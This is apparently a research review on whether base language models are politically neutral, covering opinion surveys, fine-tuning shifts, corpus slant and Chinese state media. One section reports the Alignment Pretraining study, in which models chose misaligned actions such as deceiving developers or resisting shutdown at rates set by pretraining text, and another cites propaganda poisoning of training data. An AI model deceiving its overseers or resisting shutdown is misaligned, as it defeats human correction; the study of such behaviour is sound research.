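People are usually said to have an opinion if their answer stays fairly stable when a question is reworded and reverses when the question is reversed. Few base models have been shown to meet this standard on survey questions. Consistency across paraphrases is not enough, since OLMo's constant "no" was also consistent across paraphrases.

Given the training objective, the model's probabilities may instead represent a distribution over authors. The 70 per cent for "unfair" in the tax example would then be a forecast of the writer's answer. On this view, a survey of the public is the wrong standard of comparison, because survey respondents are not the people who wrote the corpus. Near-even answers to the census questions might also be good forecasts, because the prompt doesn't identify "this person" and the correct letter in an exam paper is about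 as likely to be A as D.

A distribution over authors still depends on which authors the prompt suggests. Suppose a base model writes "unfair" 95 per cent of the time after the heading of a taxpayers' league newsletter, 80 per cent on a forum and 20 per cent in a newspaper report. To combine these figures, the researcher has to choose how much weight to give each context. Equal weights give an average of 65 per cent, while weights of 20, 30 and 50 per cent, in that order, give 53 per cent.

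This leaves a third meaning, a disposition that varies with the prompt. Haller and colleagues come close to this meaning when they argue that their results complicate the idea of a single, inherent bias. Röttger and colleagues similarly advise researchers to make claims about particular uses of a model instead of global claims about its values. Such a disposition is real and measurable, but it can be lopsided in some settings and balanced in others, so there is no single position to serve as a neutral baseline. The same is true of refusals, which also depend on the role a prompt suggests.

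## Measured opinions of base and fine-tuned models

Even if a base model has no single position, researchers can measure what changes when developers fine-tune it. They ask a model the same questions before and after fine-tuning, or ask them of a group of base models and a group of fine-tuned ones. The results for fine-tuned models are usually more reliable because these models tend to answer the question, while a base model may look neutral only because its answers have little to do with what was asked.

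### The first comparisons

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, a test built from 1,498 questions that the Pew Research Center had asked Americans about science, politics, personal relationships and other subjects. The paper compared each model's answers with those of different social groups. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) summarises the overall pattern as a conservative lean in base models and a shift to the left in models fine-tuned on human feedback.

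The result for base models may only reflect how evenly they spread their answers, but that can't explain the result for fine-tuned models. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which was fine-tuned on human feedback, gave President Joe Biden an approval rating of more than 99 per cent.

But such decisive answers also distort the comparison, because they can change which group a model most resembles even when it still favours the same answer. Suppose 60 per cent of one group approve of a president and 85 per cent of another. A model that gives "approve" a probability of 70 per cent is closer to the first group (10 points away, against 15). If fine-tuning raises that probability to 99 per cent, the model is closer to the second (14 points away, against 39).

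In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado placed chat models left of centre and base models near the middle. The chat-model result has held up. When Debevc and colleagues averaged out preferences for particular answer labels and positions, most of the larger fine-tuned models they tested still landed on the libertarian left. The base-model result is much weaker, and Rozado called it "suggestive but ultimately inconclusive". He added that the chat models' lean could still come from the pretraining corpus and appear only after fine-tuning, even if the fine-tuning is politically neutral.

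The tax example shows how that could happen. The base model's verdict depended on the kind of document, and it wrote "unfair" only 20 per cent of the time in a newspaper report. Suppose its developers fine-tune it to answer questions about cooking and travel in the style of a newspaper. If the model keeps to that style, it may call the tax unfair just as rarely in every context. The developers would have chosen only the style, and the model would have learned the opinion from its pretraining text, since none of the new examples mentioned taxes.

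Rozado's later report, *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, gives some support to the idea that base models already lean, because three of its methods found a very mild left lean in them. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) reports that Faulborn and colleagues' 2025 study often found base models fairly neutral, while fine-tuned models leaned further left on economic and cultural questions. Those results look more like the results of Rozado's political tests.

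### More neutral answers after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also change how often a model takes a side. Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Side Are You On?*, measured this with 4,600 posts on X by about 200 politicians from ruling and opposition blocs in 23 countries. They translated the posts into English and used another model to filter out uncontroversial ones. For each post, a model had to identify the position and then choose support, oppose, neutral or not sure. Five versions of the prompt asked about alignment, favourability, compatibility, agreement and support.

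The team used these prompts to compare three base models with their fine-tuned versions. The last two columns show how well the answers to the five prompt versions agreed, excluding answers of "neutral" and "not sure".

| Model | Neutral answers, base | Neutral answers, fine-tuned | Agreement, base | Agreement, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 3.1% | 22.1% | 67.8% | 68.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 11.4% | 70.1% | 73.9% |
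| Qwen2.5 14B | 5.1% | 16.2% | 63.0% | 70.3% |

A model choosing among the four labels at random would answer "neutral" a quarter of the time, so the base models' low rates of neutral answers don't come from purely random choice. They may still come from a tendency to use certain labels. The base models also changed their answers fairly often when the wording changed, so taking a side on one prompt is not good evidence of a settled position. Osman and colleagues' main results show that fine-tuning adds neutral answers, but not which side the base models took or whether fine-tuning moves the remaining answers left or right.

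Fine-tuned models still favoured some politicians. In the study's main comparison of nine models, most supported posts by US Democrats and opposed posts by Republicans. Few neutral answers stayed neutral across all the ways of asking. The Israeli model DictaLM never opposed any group, which looks more like a general tendency to agree than a political preference.

Tam examined the same Llama model's internal activity to find out why its advocacy disappeared after fine-tuning. Tam trained a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks this activity down into separate features, on the model's activity as it processed tweets from members of Congress. Five features matched recognisable political rhetoric, such as attacks on Biden or progressive campaigning on abortion and guns. These features were active on some of the 84 prompts in the base model, but all five stayed at zero on every prompt in the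 fine-tuned model.

Tam then strengthened individual features while the models were writing. The base model had called federal diversity programmes a good idea, but it called them "a joke" when the anti-Biden feature was turned up. In both cases, the fine-tuned model described what the programmes are designed to do.

These results support Tam's view that fine-tuning leaves partisan knowledge in place but disconnects it from the text, although the earlier experiments on the fine-tuned model's activity suggest the disconnection is incomplete. The features are also imperfect labels for politics, since the one for progressive campaigning on abortion and guns was active on prompts about breakfast and buying a car.

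Tam suggests that forced choice may produce the left lean found in other studies. A model that would list both sides in free writing has to pick one on a test, and its picks may happen to be scored as left-wing. Forced choice cannot explain all of the lean, since the models in Osman and colleagues' main comparison could answer "neutral" and also wrote free replies, and most still sided with Democrats.

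### Favouring countries

Some of the best evidence that fine-tuning can add a slant concerns countries rather than political parties. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) tested seven base models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and the chat models made from them. They wrote 79 short accounts of disputes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and inserted names from 28 pairs of countries. Each model had to choose which country had acted more justifiably and, separately, which had acted less justifiably. The main analysis used the 31 accounts for which the chosen country usually changed when the question was reversed.

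The score is the difference between the logarithms of the two answers' probabilities, known as the log-odds:

log P(A) − log P(B)

Bladon and Bent averaged the log-odds over both orders of the countries and set the signs so that a positive score favours China. Averaging log-odds corrects for a preference for the letter A better than averaging probabilities does. In the earlier example, averaging the probabilities shrank a 70 per cent leaning towards "unfair" to 54 per cent, but averaging the log-odds and converting back gives 70 per cent. This works as long as the preference for A multiplies the odds by the same amount in both orders.

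All the base models except Mistral 7B gave the two letters a combined probability of at least 99 per cent, so the method captured nearly all of their predictions. The table shows the four Chinese models' scores on English prompts.

| Model | Developer | Base | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Alibaba | −0.15 | +2.91 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | Baichuan | −0.25 | +0.17 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 01.AI | −0.47 | −0.72 |
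| GLM 4 9B | Zhipu AI | −1.47 | −0.10 |

Qwen's base model was not significantly different from neutral, but the fine-tuned version favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1. Instructing it to answer as neutrally as possible reduced this preference but did not eliminate it. The preference also extended to invented countries, among which the model rated the Chinese-sounding "Zhaodong" highest and the English-sounding "Bretherland" lowest.

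The three Western models, made by Mistral AI, Meta and Google, all moved against China. Six of the seven models moved in the direction associated with their developer's home country or region, though with so few models this could be chance (p = 0.125). GLM's base version was so unlike the others that Bladon and Bent suspect it had already been trained on instruction-style data, and they therefore left it out of their claim that base models are nearly neutral.

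The size of the slant depends on the method. When Qwen wrote a sentence or two of reasoning before choosing, its score fell to +0.84 and its choices were almost evenly divided. The scenarios leave out Taiwan, Xinjiang and other subjects on which Chinese developers' preferences are strongest. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that base models may have preferences that multiple-choice questions don't reveal, and that developers may have caused the shift by accident while training for something else.

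### Cultural values

Studies of cultural values usually compare models' answers with people's answers to the World Values Survey, which covers social, political and moral attitudes in many countries. Most available results are for fine-tuned models. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an evaluation of five GPT models whose answers most closely resembled those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) tests whether naming a country in the prompt brings the answers of GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models closer to that country's. Without a base model for comparison, such studies cannot show which stage of training produced the resemblance.

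*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) tested a base model, Llama 3.1 70B, and three successive versions that Ai2 had fine-tuned from it for its Tülu 3 project. Each model read a description of a real survey respondent, about 60 words long, that gave the person's age, country, religion and general outlook. The model then predicted the person's answer to a survey question. The test covered 10,000 answers to six questions, from respondents in 12 countries.

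Ziaei measured spread as well as accuracy. Spread is the standard deviation of the predicted answers divided by that of people's real answers, so a spread of 1 means the predictions varied as much as the real answers did. The table separates five Western countries (Australia, Germany, Great Britain, the Netherlands and the United States) from the seven others, which include Brazil, China and Nigeria.

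| Stage | Accuracy | Spread, Western countries | Spread, other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.3% | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After demonstrations | 51.2% | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After preference training | 49.7% | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After reinforcement learning | 50.6% | 0.83 | 0.45 |

The base model's predictions varied too much, and the excess was about the same in both groups of countries. Training on demonstrations halved the overall spread and opened a gap between the groups, but barely improved accuracy. The later stages did not close the gap. In models built on Qwen 3.5 9B, however, the gap was at most 0.08, so its size also depends on the base model.

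None of the four versions predicted individuals well. Always giving the most common answer to each question would have been right 52.6 per cent of the time. Some of the base model's extra spread may therefore be noise. Random answers on a ten-point scale have a standard deviation of 2.87, compared with 1.99 among Nigerian respondents asked whether a man is justified in beating his wife. But random answers could not have reached 50 per cent accuracy, and the base model's distribution of answers was closer to the real one than any other model's in the study.

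On the question about wife-beating, GPT-4o and a version of Tülu 3 that Ziaei had fine-tuned on other survey answers predicted "never justifiable" for every respondent. The average answer in Kenya was 3.44 on a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). Many people would want an assistant to condemn domestic violence, but "never justifiable" is a poor prediction of how Kenyans answered the survey.

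The experiment measures how models portray other people, which may differ from the values they express when the prompt doesn't describe a person. Ziaei also gave every prompt in English, although many of the respondents had answered in other languages.

### The language of the prompt

The opinions measured in fine-tuned models vary with the language of the test. Gurgurov and colleagues gave the Political Compass Test to seven fine-tuned models in 14 languages, with 11 wordings of the surrounding prompt. Larger models generally scored further towards the libertarian left, and English was often among the languages furthest in that direction. Turkish, Polish, Slovenian and Persian did not consistently follow this pattern. For Aya Expanse 32B, a multilingual model, scores differed significantly in 53 of the 91 language pairs on the social scale and 44 on the economic scale.

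Gurgurov and colleagues did not test base models, but Bladon and Bent did. When they switched the scenarios from English to Chinese, all seven base models moved towards China, by between 0.06 and 0.81. Seven independent models would all move in the same direction by chance less than 2 per cent of the time. These models probably share some training text, so they are not fully independent, and another language model translated the scenarios. Even so, the shift is evidence that base models' preferences already vary with language. Five of the seven fine-tuned models also moved towards China, and on average fine-tuning did not significantly increase the effect.

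In French, Mistral's fine-tuned model went from disfavouring France (−1.46) to favouring it (+0.45). That result is less certain because, in English, the model gave the two answer letters a combined probability of only 9 per cent.

### Whether fine-tuning adds a slant or builds on one

These studies could mean that fine-tuning adds a slant the base model did not have, or that it amplifies or hides a slant that was already there.

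Simple amplification strengthens a preference without changing its direction. For example, a base model that gives an answer a probability of 55 per cent has log-odds of 0.20. If fine-tuning multiplies the log-odds by 20, they become 4.0, which is a probability of about 98 per cent. Qwen's shift doesn't fit this pattern, because its base model scored slightly below zero. Even if the base score were at the top of its margin of error, +0.04, fine-tuning would have had to multiply it more than seventyfold. Fine-tuning therefore probably added most of Qwen's preference for China, at least as this test measures it. The three Western models' base versions already scored slightly against China, so their shifts fit either amplification or addition.

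Research on job applications also fits the first reading. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* cites a 2026 study in which fine-tuned models favoured women and Black applicants and disadvantaged applicants with disabilities, while the effects in base models were much weaker.

The results on race and Tam's experiment fit the idea that fine-tuning hides something. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* also describes research in which models showed little open prejudice when a prompt named a person's race, but substantial bias when the prompt only implied it by using African American English. The contrast was strongest in models fine-tuned with human feedback. In another study, further training on preferences reduced explicit bias but not implicit bias.

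*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) provides unreliable evidence that fine-tuning left one model's political slant nearly unchanged. It scored models on political role-play, with positive numbers meaning left-leaning values, and gave "Qwen Base" 25.7 and its fine-tuned counterpart 26.1. But the model labelled "Qwen Base" appears to be an earlier chat release, and another table in the paper gives the two scores as 20.0 and 25.2.

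The evidence does not yet show whether fine-tuning creates the left lean of chat models or amplifies one already present in base models. Rozado's political tests cannot distinguish a neutral base model from an incoherent one, but his other methods found a mild left lean, which would fit amplification. The lean could also arise because fine-tuning trains a model to write in one of the many voices in its training text, in which case both pretraining and fine-tuning contribute. Ceron and colleagues found that most base models' stances follow the slant of their training text, so it is unlikely that models have no political leanings before fine-tuning.

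Most of these comparisons use small open models. Tam, Osman and colleagues, and Bladon and Bent tested base models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, while Ziaei tested one with 70 billion. Outsiders cannot repeat the experiments on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, because the developers do not release the base models. Results from small models may not hold for larger ones, since larger fine-tuned models tend to lean further left. Most studies also compare models only before and after fine-tuning, so they cannot show whether demonstrations, preferences or safety training caused a change.

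## How far the training text explains a model's opinions

If base models lean one way before fine-tuning, their training text is the obvious place to look for the cause. Researchers can look for a correlation by comparing the opinions in a corpus with those of the model trained on it. To test whether the text causes the lean, they can change the text and train again.

### The political balance of training text

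Ceron and colleagues made the broadest comparison so far. They chose Pythia 12B, Falcon2 11B and the smaller Olmo 3, three models whose corpora barely overlap. They could also examine Olmo 3's mid-training and fine-tuning text. They left out code and mathematics, and had two language models label documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. The neutral label covers pages with no political content as well as centrist ones.

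| Text | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| Dolma 3 Mix | Olmo 3, main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolma 3 Dolmino Mix | Olmo 3, mid-training | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| Demonstrations | Olmo 3, fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
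| Preference pairs | Olmo 3, fine-tuning | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

About 5 per cent of the pretraining documents took a political side, and in every corpus more of these leaned left than right. The fine-tuning text had less political content, but that content was more lopsided. Its common topics included harmful stereotypes and respect for diversity, so some of the imbalance may come from examples that teach an assistant to refuse offensive requests.

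Errors in the classifier's labels could push the ratios either way. On news articles that people had labelled, the classifier identified 75 per cent of the right-leaning articles but only 59 per cent of the left-leaning ones, so the true imbalance could be larger. It also labelled 14 per cent of the neutral articles as political. That rate must be much lower for ordinary web pages, but nearly all of those pages are neutral. If the classifier mislabelled just 2 per cent of the neutral pages, those mistakes would make up about a third of the documents it labelled political.

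As a check, Ceron and colleagues counted the labelled documents that came from left-leaning and right-leaning news outlets. In the three corpora that record web addresses, left-leaning outlets supplied 80 to 86 per cent of the matched documents. This is weaker support than it seems, because 74 of the 94 outlets on the list (79 per cent) count as left-leaning. A corpus that drew equally on every outlet would show almost the same imbalance.

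The left-right scale is also based on American politics. The classifier's instructions describe the two sides as Republican and Democratic, and list "death tax" as a sign of right-leaning text and "estate tax" as a sign of left-leaning text. Readers elsewhere might put the centre in a different place. The overall ratio also doesn't show the balance on any one subject. Taxation was a particular focus of right-leaning documents, so even in a corpus with twice as many left-leaning documents, most of the text about a new tax could describe it as unfair.

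### Comparing a model's stances with its corpus

Ceron and colleagues then compared the text with the models on eight policies, such as expanding the welfare state and restricting migration. They defined a corpus's stance on a policy as

(S − O) / (S + O)

Here S is the number of documents that support the policy and O is the number that oppose it. In the Pile, 971 documents supported a larger welfare state and 447 opposed it, which gives a stance of 0.37. The team measured the models' stances on the same scale, from −1 to 1, using 239 statements from European websites that help voters choose a party. They gave each model 72 versions of every statement and sampled 30 answers to each version.

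The average correlation between a model's stances and those of its training text was 0.88. For the Olmo 3 base model and its main pretraining text, it was 0.92. For Pythia it was 0.66, which was not significantly different from zero, because Pythia gave many invalid answers. Pythia slightly supported restricting migration, although more documents in its training text, the Pile, oppose such restrictions than support them.

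These correlations are less informative than their size suggests. Each rests on only eight data points, and the wording of the policies helps to produce a high figure, because a left-leaning source would support four of them and oppose the other four. Suppose a corpus scores 0.4 on every policy the left supports and −0.4 on every policy it opposes, while a model scores 0.1 and −0.1. The correlation is 1, even though the two share only a general lean to the left.

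The corpora are also too similar to show where a particular model got its stances. The stances in RefinedWeb and the Pile correlate at 0.997, so Falcon2 would match the Pile about as well as it matches RefinedWeb, its own corpus. The result could reflect English writing on the web in general. Ceron and colleagues describe it as an association, not proof of cause.

Even so, most of the base models had detectable stances on most of the policies, and these stances leaned the same way as the text. This is evidence that the models are not neutral.

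### Whether filters create the slant

The political stances of the four pretraining corpora correlate at 0.96 on average and point in the same direction, although different teams filtered the corpora in different ways. This similarity counts against the common suspicion that developers' filters are the main source of the political slant, because different filters should then have produced different stances. The Pile and RefinedWeb, which Ceron and colleagues call the least curated, also have the highest ratios of left-leaning to right-leaning documents. Heavier curation therefore did not go together with a stronger lean to the left, although these corpora differ in their sources as well as their filters.

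Curation may still affect how strong a stance is. Doubling the strength of every stance in a corpus would leave its correlations with other corpora unchanged, so two corpora can be highly correlated even if their stances differ greatly in strength. The Pile and RefinedWeb differed significantly from both Olmo 3 corpora in how strongly they favoured international cooperation and opposed free-market policies.

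None of the four corpora is an unfiltered crawl. If the crawler or every team's filters added the same lean, comparing the finished corpora would not reveal it. Researchers could measure what each filter adds by running the same classifier on a crawl before and after filtering.

The most likely explanation for now is that much of the slant comes from who writes in English online and which of their pages a crawler can reach. That would make the people who design filters less responsible for the slant, but it would not make the pretraining distribution a neutral baseline, because a base model can inherit a slant that nobody chose.

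### Training on partisan text

In an early test of cause and effect, Feng, Park and colleagues (*From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, 2023) continued the pretraining of two small models, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. RoBERTa predicts missing words instead of the next one. They used six collections of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from news sites and Reddit, all of similar size, and removed posts that a classifier labeled hateful.

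Training on left- or right-leaning text generally moved the models in the same direction on the Political Compass Test. The largest change came from left-leaning Reddit posts, which moved RoBERTa from 2.97 to −3.03 on the social scale, where positive scores are authoritarian. Most shifts were much smaller. News articles changed RoBERTa's social score by 0.64 on average, about half the scatter that Debevc and colleagues expected from random answers. Some individual shifts could therefore be noise, even though the overall pattern followed the text.

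Feng and colleagues suspected that the shifts were small because of the amount of new text and the length of training. Brief further training on partisan text may do little to a model already trained on a large corpus. Changing the original corpus could have a greater effect, but that requires pretraining a new model for each version of the corpus.

### Training on text about AI

One team has done this for another subject, the behaviour of AI systems. Researchers call an AI misaligned if it pursues goals its developers did not intend, for example by deceiving them or resisting shutdown. The web contains a lot of fiction and research about such systems, and a base model asked to continue a text as an AI assistant might imitate them.

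In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each pretrained on about 550 billion tokens, mostly from the web corpus DCLM. For one model, the team removed documents about AI using a blocklist that flagged 9.3 per cent of the main pretraining documents. For two others, it added documents written by language models, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

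The team then tested the base models on 4,174 scenarios that each offered two actions, one of them misaligned. The added documents described situations like those in some of the scenarios. The team held back the rest to see whether the effect would extend to situations the documents didn't cover. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

| Pretraining text | Scenarios with matching documents | Scenarios held back |
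|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

In this study, the training text very probably caused the differences between the models, because they had the same design and the same training stages. But the team could train each model only once, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences. The documents about badly behaved AI did not change the results on the held-out scenarios. Choosing between two written options is also a simple test, and may not predict what a more capable system would do.

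Adding just 1 per cent of the text may have had such a large effect because few ordinary web pages show an AI considering whether to deceive its developers, so the added documents could make up most of the examples of that situation. Similarly, a small campaign could greatly influence a model's opinion of an obscure tax.

Pretraining on Tice and colleagues' unchanged corpus did not produce the "relatively neutral substrate" that, they point out, the usual focus on fine-tuning assumes. The model's figure of 45 per cent partly reflects what people happened to write about AI, and it might have been different if they had written less science fiction.

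### Models trained on old text

Another way to change the training text is to cut it off at an earlier date. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) surveys several such models, including TypewriterLM, trained on 54 billion tokens of English from before 1913, and Ranke-4B, a set of models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. If a base model is neutral because it reproduces what people wrote, a model trained on text up to 1913 should be as neutral as one trained on text up to 2024, even though opinion on many subjects changed between those dates.

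The clearest measurements of these models are of how well they predict text, not what opinions they express. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports the average prediction penalty in bits per byte, where lower is better. TypewriterLM's base model scored 1.24 on text from before its cutoff and 1.60 on later text. Part of the difference is not due to the 1913 cutoff, since Llama 3.1, with a cutoff in 2023, also did worse on the later text.

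In *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), participants predict whether Talkie-1930, a model trained on 260 billion tokens from before 1930, will judge a situation good, bad or neither. This tests how well people today understand the model, not whether its judgments match those of people in 1930. *Chronologic* (2026) cautions that the surviving written record is a biased sample of the past and that a model of texts may not capture how their writers thought.

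### State media in Chinese training text

Governments can influence a corpus without dealing with its developers. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected about 730,000 Chinese news articles that the state had scripted or distributed through an official app. They looked for long stretches of the same wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus derived from Common Crawl.

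Matches appeared in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent, about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that named particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still keep most of the material. People or their software posted all this text, as premise 2 requires, but a government had decided the content of much of it.

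Waight and colleagues continued pretraining Llama 2 13B on three kinds of Chinese text: scripted articles, unscripted articles from state-controlled media on similar topics and dates, and other web pages. They then fine-tuned each version in English. After 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers to Chinese questions about China's politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's in almost 80 per cent of comparisons. The other two kinds of text also made the answers more favourable, but less so.

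After 64,000 documents, the version trained on scripted articles called China a democracy. The version trained on ordinary web pages called it an autocracy. Llama 2 had been trained on relatively little Chinese text before the experiment, which may have made it easier to influence than a model trained on a lot of it.

The evidence about commercial models is only correlational, because outsiders cannot change their training text. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, and judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75 per cent of the time. For questions about other subjects, they chose the Chinese answer about half the time. Across 37 countries whose languages are spoken mostly within their borders, models' answers in those languages tended to be more favourable to the government where the press was less free. Good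 Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US based LLMs* reports the same pattern for the much newer GPT-5.5 in 38 countries.

Other differences between languages could contribute. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* notes that Chinese text also reflects social norms and online habits unrelated to politics. It adds that censorship keeps some kinds of writing off the web and therefore out of the training text. A search for copied articles cannot detect this missing writing, so the count in CulturaX may understate the state's influence.

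Waight and colleagues believe governments have so far influenced models unintentionally, but warn that they now have a reason to do it deliberately. *Pretraining data can be poisoned through computational propaganda* (Graf and colleagues, 2026), which Ceron and colleagues cite, argues that organised online propaganda can contaminate pretraining data.

### How much survives fine-tuning

Olmo 3's political stances leaned the same way in the base model and after every stage of fine-tuning that Ceron and colleagues tested. The fine-tuning text also leaned the same way as the pretraining text, so this result does not show whether the model kept its original stances or learned them again.

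The experiments that changed only the pretraining text are better evidence. Llama 2's shift towards China's government persisted after fine-tuning in English. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four models on the same demonstrations and preference pairs, then instructed them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model pretrained with added text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the model with unchanged text.

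However, after fine-tuning, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI chose the misaligned action less often than the model trained on unchanged text, though it had chosen it more often before. A base model's tendency may therefore affect the fine-tuned model without predicting which way that model will lean. The safety examples in this fine-tuning also dealt mainly with users' harmful requests, not an AI's own ambitions, so they did little to contradict the earlier training text.

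In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a task in which a model assigns ships to trade routes. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who obey a charter of rules. After general instruction training, they fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples of the task in which following the charter and maximising profit always meant choosing the same ship. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time.

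The team then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, with ones that put profit first. The model followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time, although it would still describe the rules and state a preference for them. In an experiment with another model, the earlier training also had much less effect when the team used reinforcement learning instead of demonstrations.

An invented charter is probably easier to override than a political opinion that appears in many contexts across millions of pages of a model's training text. Baines and colleagues also trained directly on the task they tested, whereas most fine-tuning data never mentions most political disputes. If their result does carry over to politics, a lean for or against a tax that a model picked up from its corpus could survive fine-tuning on cooking and travel, but a few hundred examples about the tax might reverse what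 the model writes. The model could also still state the old view when asked directly, so a questionnaire might miss the change.

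## Reproducing the distribution of views versus treating views impartially

The pretraining objective rewards a base model for reproducing the stances in its training text. Premise 3 of the argument for a value-free base model adds that a model that does this takes no side. Whether that is true depends on whether "neutral" means reproducing the distribution of views or treating views impartially.

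A model mirrors a source on a question if it gives every view as often as that view occurs in the source:

P(v | x) = f(v | x) for every view v

Here x is the question, P is the probability that the model's answer expresses view v, and f is the share of v in the source. The definition is incomplete until someone names the source and decides what to count in it.

A model is impartial between views if it holds them to the same standard. It requires equally good evidence for each, states each with equal care, and would swap its treatment of them if their evidence were swapped. An impartial model can still give one view more space or judge it better supported, but not because more people hold it.

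In *Neutrality and Impartiality*, a 1975 book on the political commitments of universities, the philosopher Alan Montefiore grouped neutrality with indifference and detachment, and impartiality with objectivity and open-mindedness. In this sense, a neighbour who stays out of a quarrel is neutral, while a judge who applies the same law to both parties is impartial, even though the ruling helps one of them. In everyday speech, people call both of them neutral, as well as an opinion poll that reports everyone's answers accurately.

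A model that reproduces the distribution of views in its training text is detached in one sense, since it doesn't weigh those views, but when it writes "unfair", that word favours one side of the dispute. Political philosophers face a similar ambiguity about state neutrality. According to *Neutrality, Political*, the principle could require neutral reasons for a law or, more strictly, an equal impact on everyone. A developer who collects text without regard to opinion has neutral reasons, but the resulting model may still help one side more.

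Impartiality is harder to measure than how closely a model reproduces the distribution of views. *NewsBench* (2026) tests for impartiality using editorial rules that experts derived from norms in journalism, government and political institutions. Signs of bias include accepting a loaded premise, refusing selectively, leaving out information and demanding more proof from one side. *NewsBench* doesn't claim that its definition of impartiality is the only or best one.

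*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) instead chooses among answers by the share of readers on each side who approve of them. It first discards any answer if another has more approval from one side and at least as much from the other. From the rest, it picks the answer with the smallest gap in approval between the sides. Suppose left-leaning readers approve of three answers at rates of 80, 60 and 50 per cent, and right-leaning readers at 40, 58 and 50 per cent. The third answer has no gap, but it is discarded because both sides approve of the second more. The second then wins because its gap is 2 points, compared with 40 for the first. This method weights both sides equally whatever their size, so it doesn't reproduce the distribution of views. It isn't quite impartial either, because both sides may approve of an answer that is false or evasive.

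### A source divided 70 to 30

In the tax example, 70 per cent of the verdicts in the source are "unfair" and 30 per cent are "fair". Even a model that has learned these proportions perfectly will reproduce them only under some settings. One such setting is temperature, written T, which changes the probability of "unfair" to

0.7^(1/T) / (0.7^(1/T) + 0.3^(1/T))

The table compares the results with an impartial answer, assuming that both verdicts have reasonable arguments behind them.

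| How the model answers | Answers presenting "unfair" | Answers presenting "fair" |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling at temperature 1 | 70% | 30% |
| Sampling at temperature 0.5 | 84% | 16% |
| Sampling at temperature 2 | 60% | 40% |
| Always taking the likeliest continuation | 100% | 0% |
| Setting out both views | 100% | 100% |

The same trained model reproduces its source's distribution of views in the first row but not in the next three, so the match doesn't depend on the model alone. A company that lowers the temperature to make answers more predictable also increases the majority view's share of those answers.

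Even at temperature 1, the balance exists only across many answers. Someone who asks once gets one verdict, and there is a 17 per cent chance that five people all get "unfair". Tam gave a base model the politically neutral opening "Donald Trump's presidency was", and it continued with "a disaster for the environment". Other samples might have praised him, but someone who read only this one wouldn't know that.

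Sampling is impartial in the sense that who benefits from a draw doesn't affect its outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this purely formal impartiality from moral impartiality, and notes that giving everyone's interests equal or adequate consideration goes well beyond it. A lottery is formally impartial even if one side holds 70 of the 100 tickets.

### Three kinds of pluralism

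Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three ways in which a model can represent people who disagree:

- An Overton pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.
- A steerably pluralistic model can answer faithfully from a perspective that someone specifies, such as a religion or a school of thought.
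- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

The third kind is mirroring, with a group of people as the source. The first is close to impartiality, although a model can include every reasonable view without holding them all to the same standard. Sorensen and colleagues think each kind suits different uses, and that one model may be unable to satisfy all of them.

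They also suggest that standard fine-tuning reduces distributional pluralism, because preference fine-tuning, unlike pretraining, doesn't reward a model for matching how often people give each answer. To test this, they compared models' answers to an international opinion survey with those of real respondents. The table gives the Jensen–Shannon distance between each model's answers and Americans' answers, which is zero when the two distributions are identical.

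| Model | Base | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| GPT-3 | 0.40 | 0.42 |

The base models were also closer to Japanese and German respondents. GPT-3 was the only exception on a personality questionnaire, and the team couldn't confirm which versions of it OpenAI was offering.

### The best case for base models

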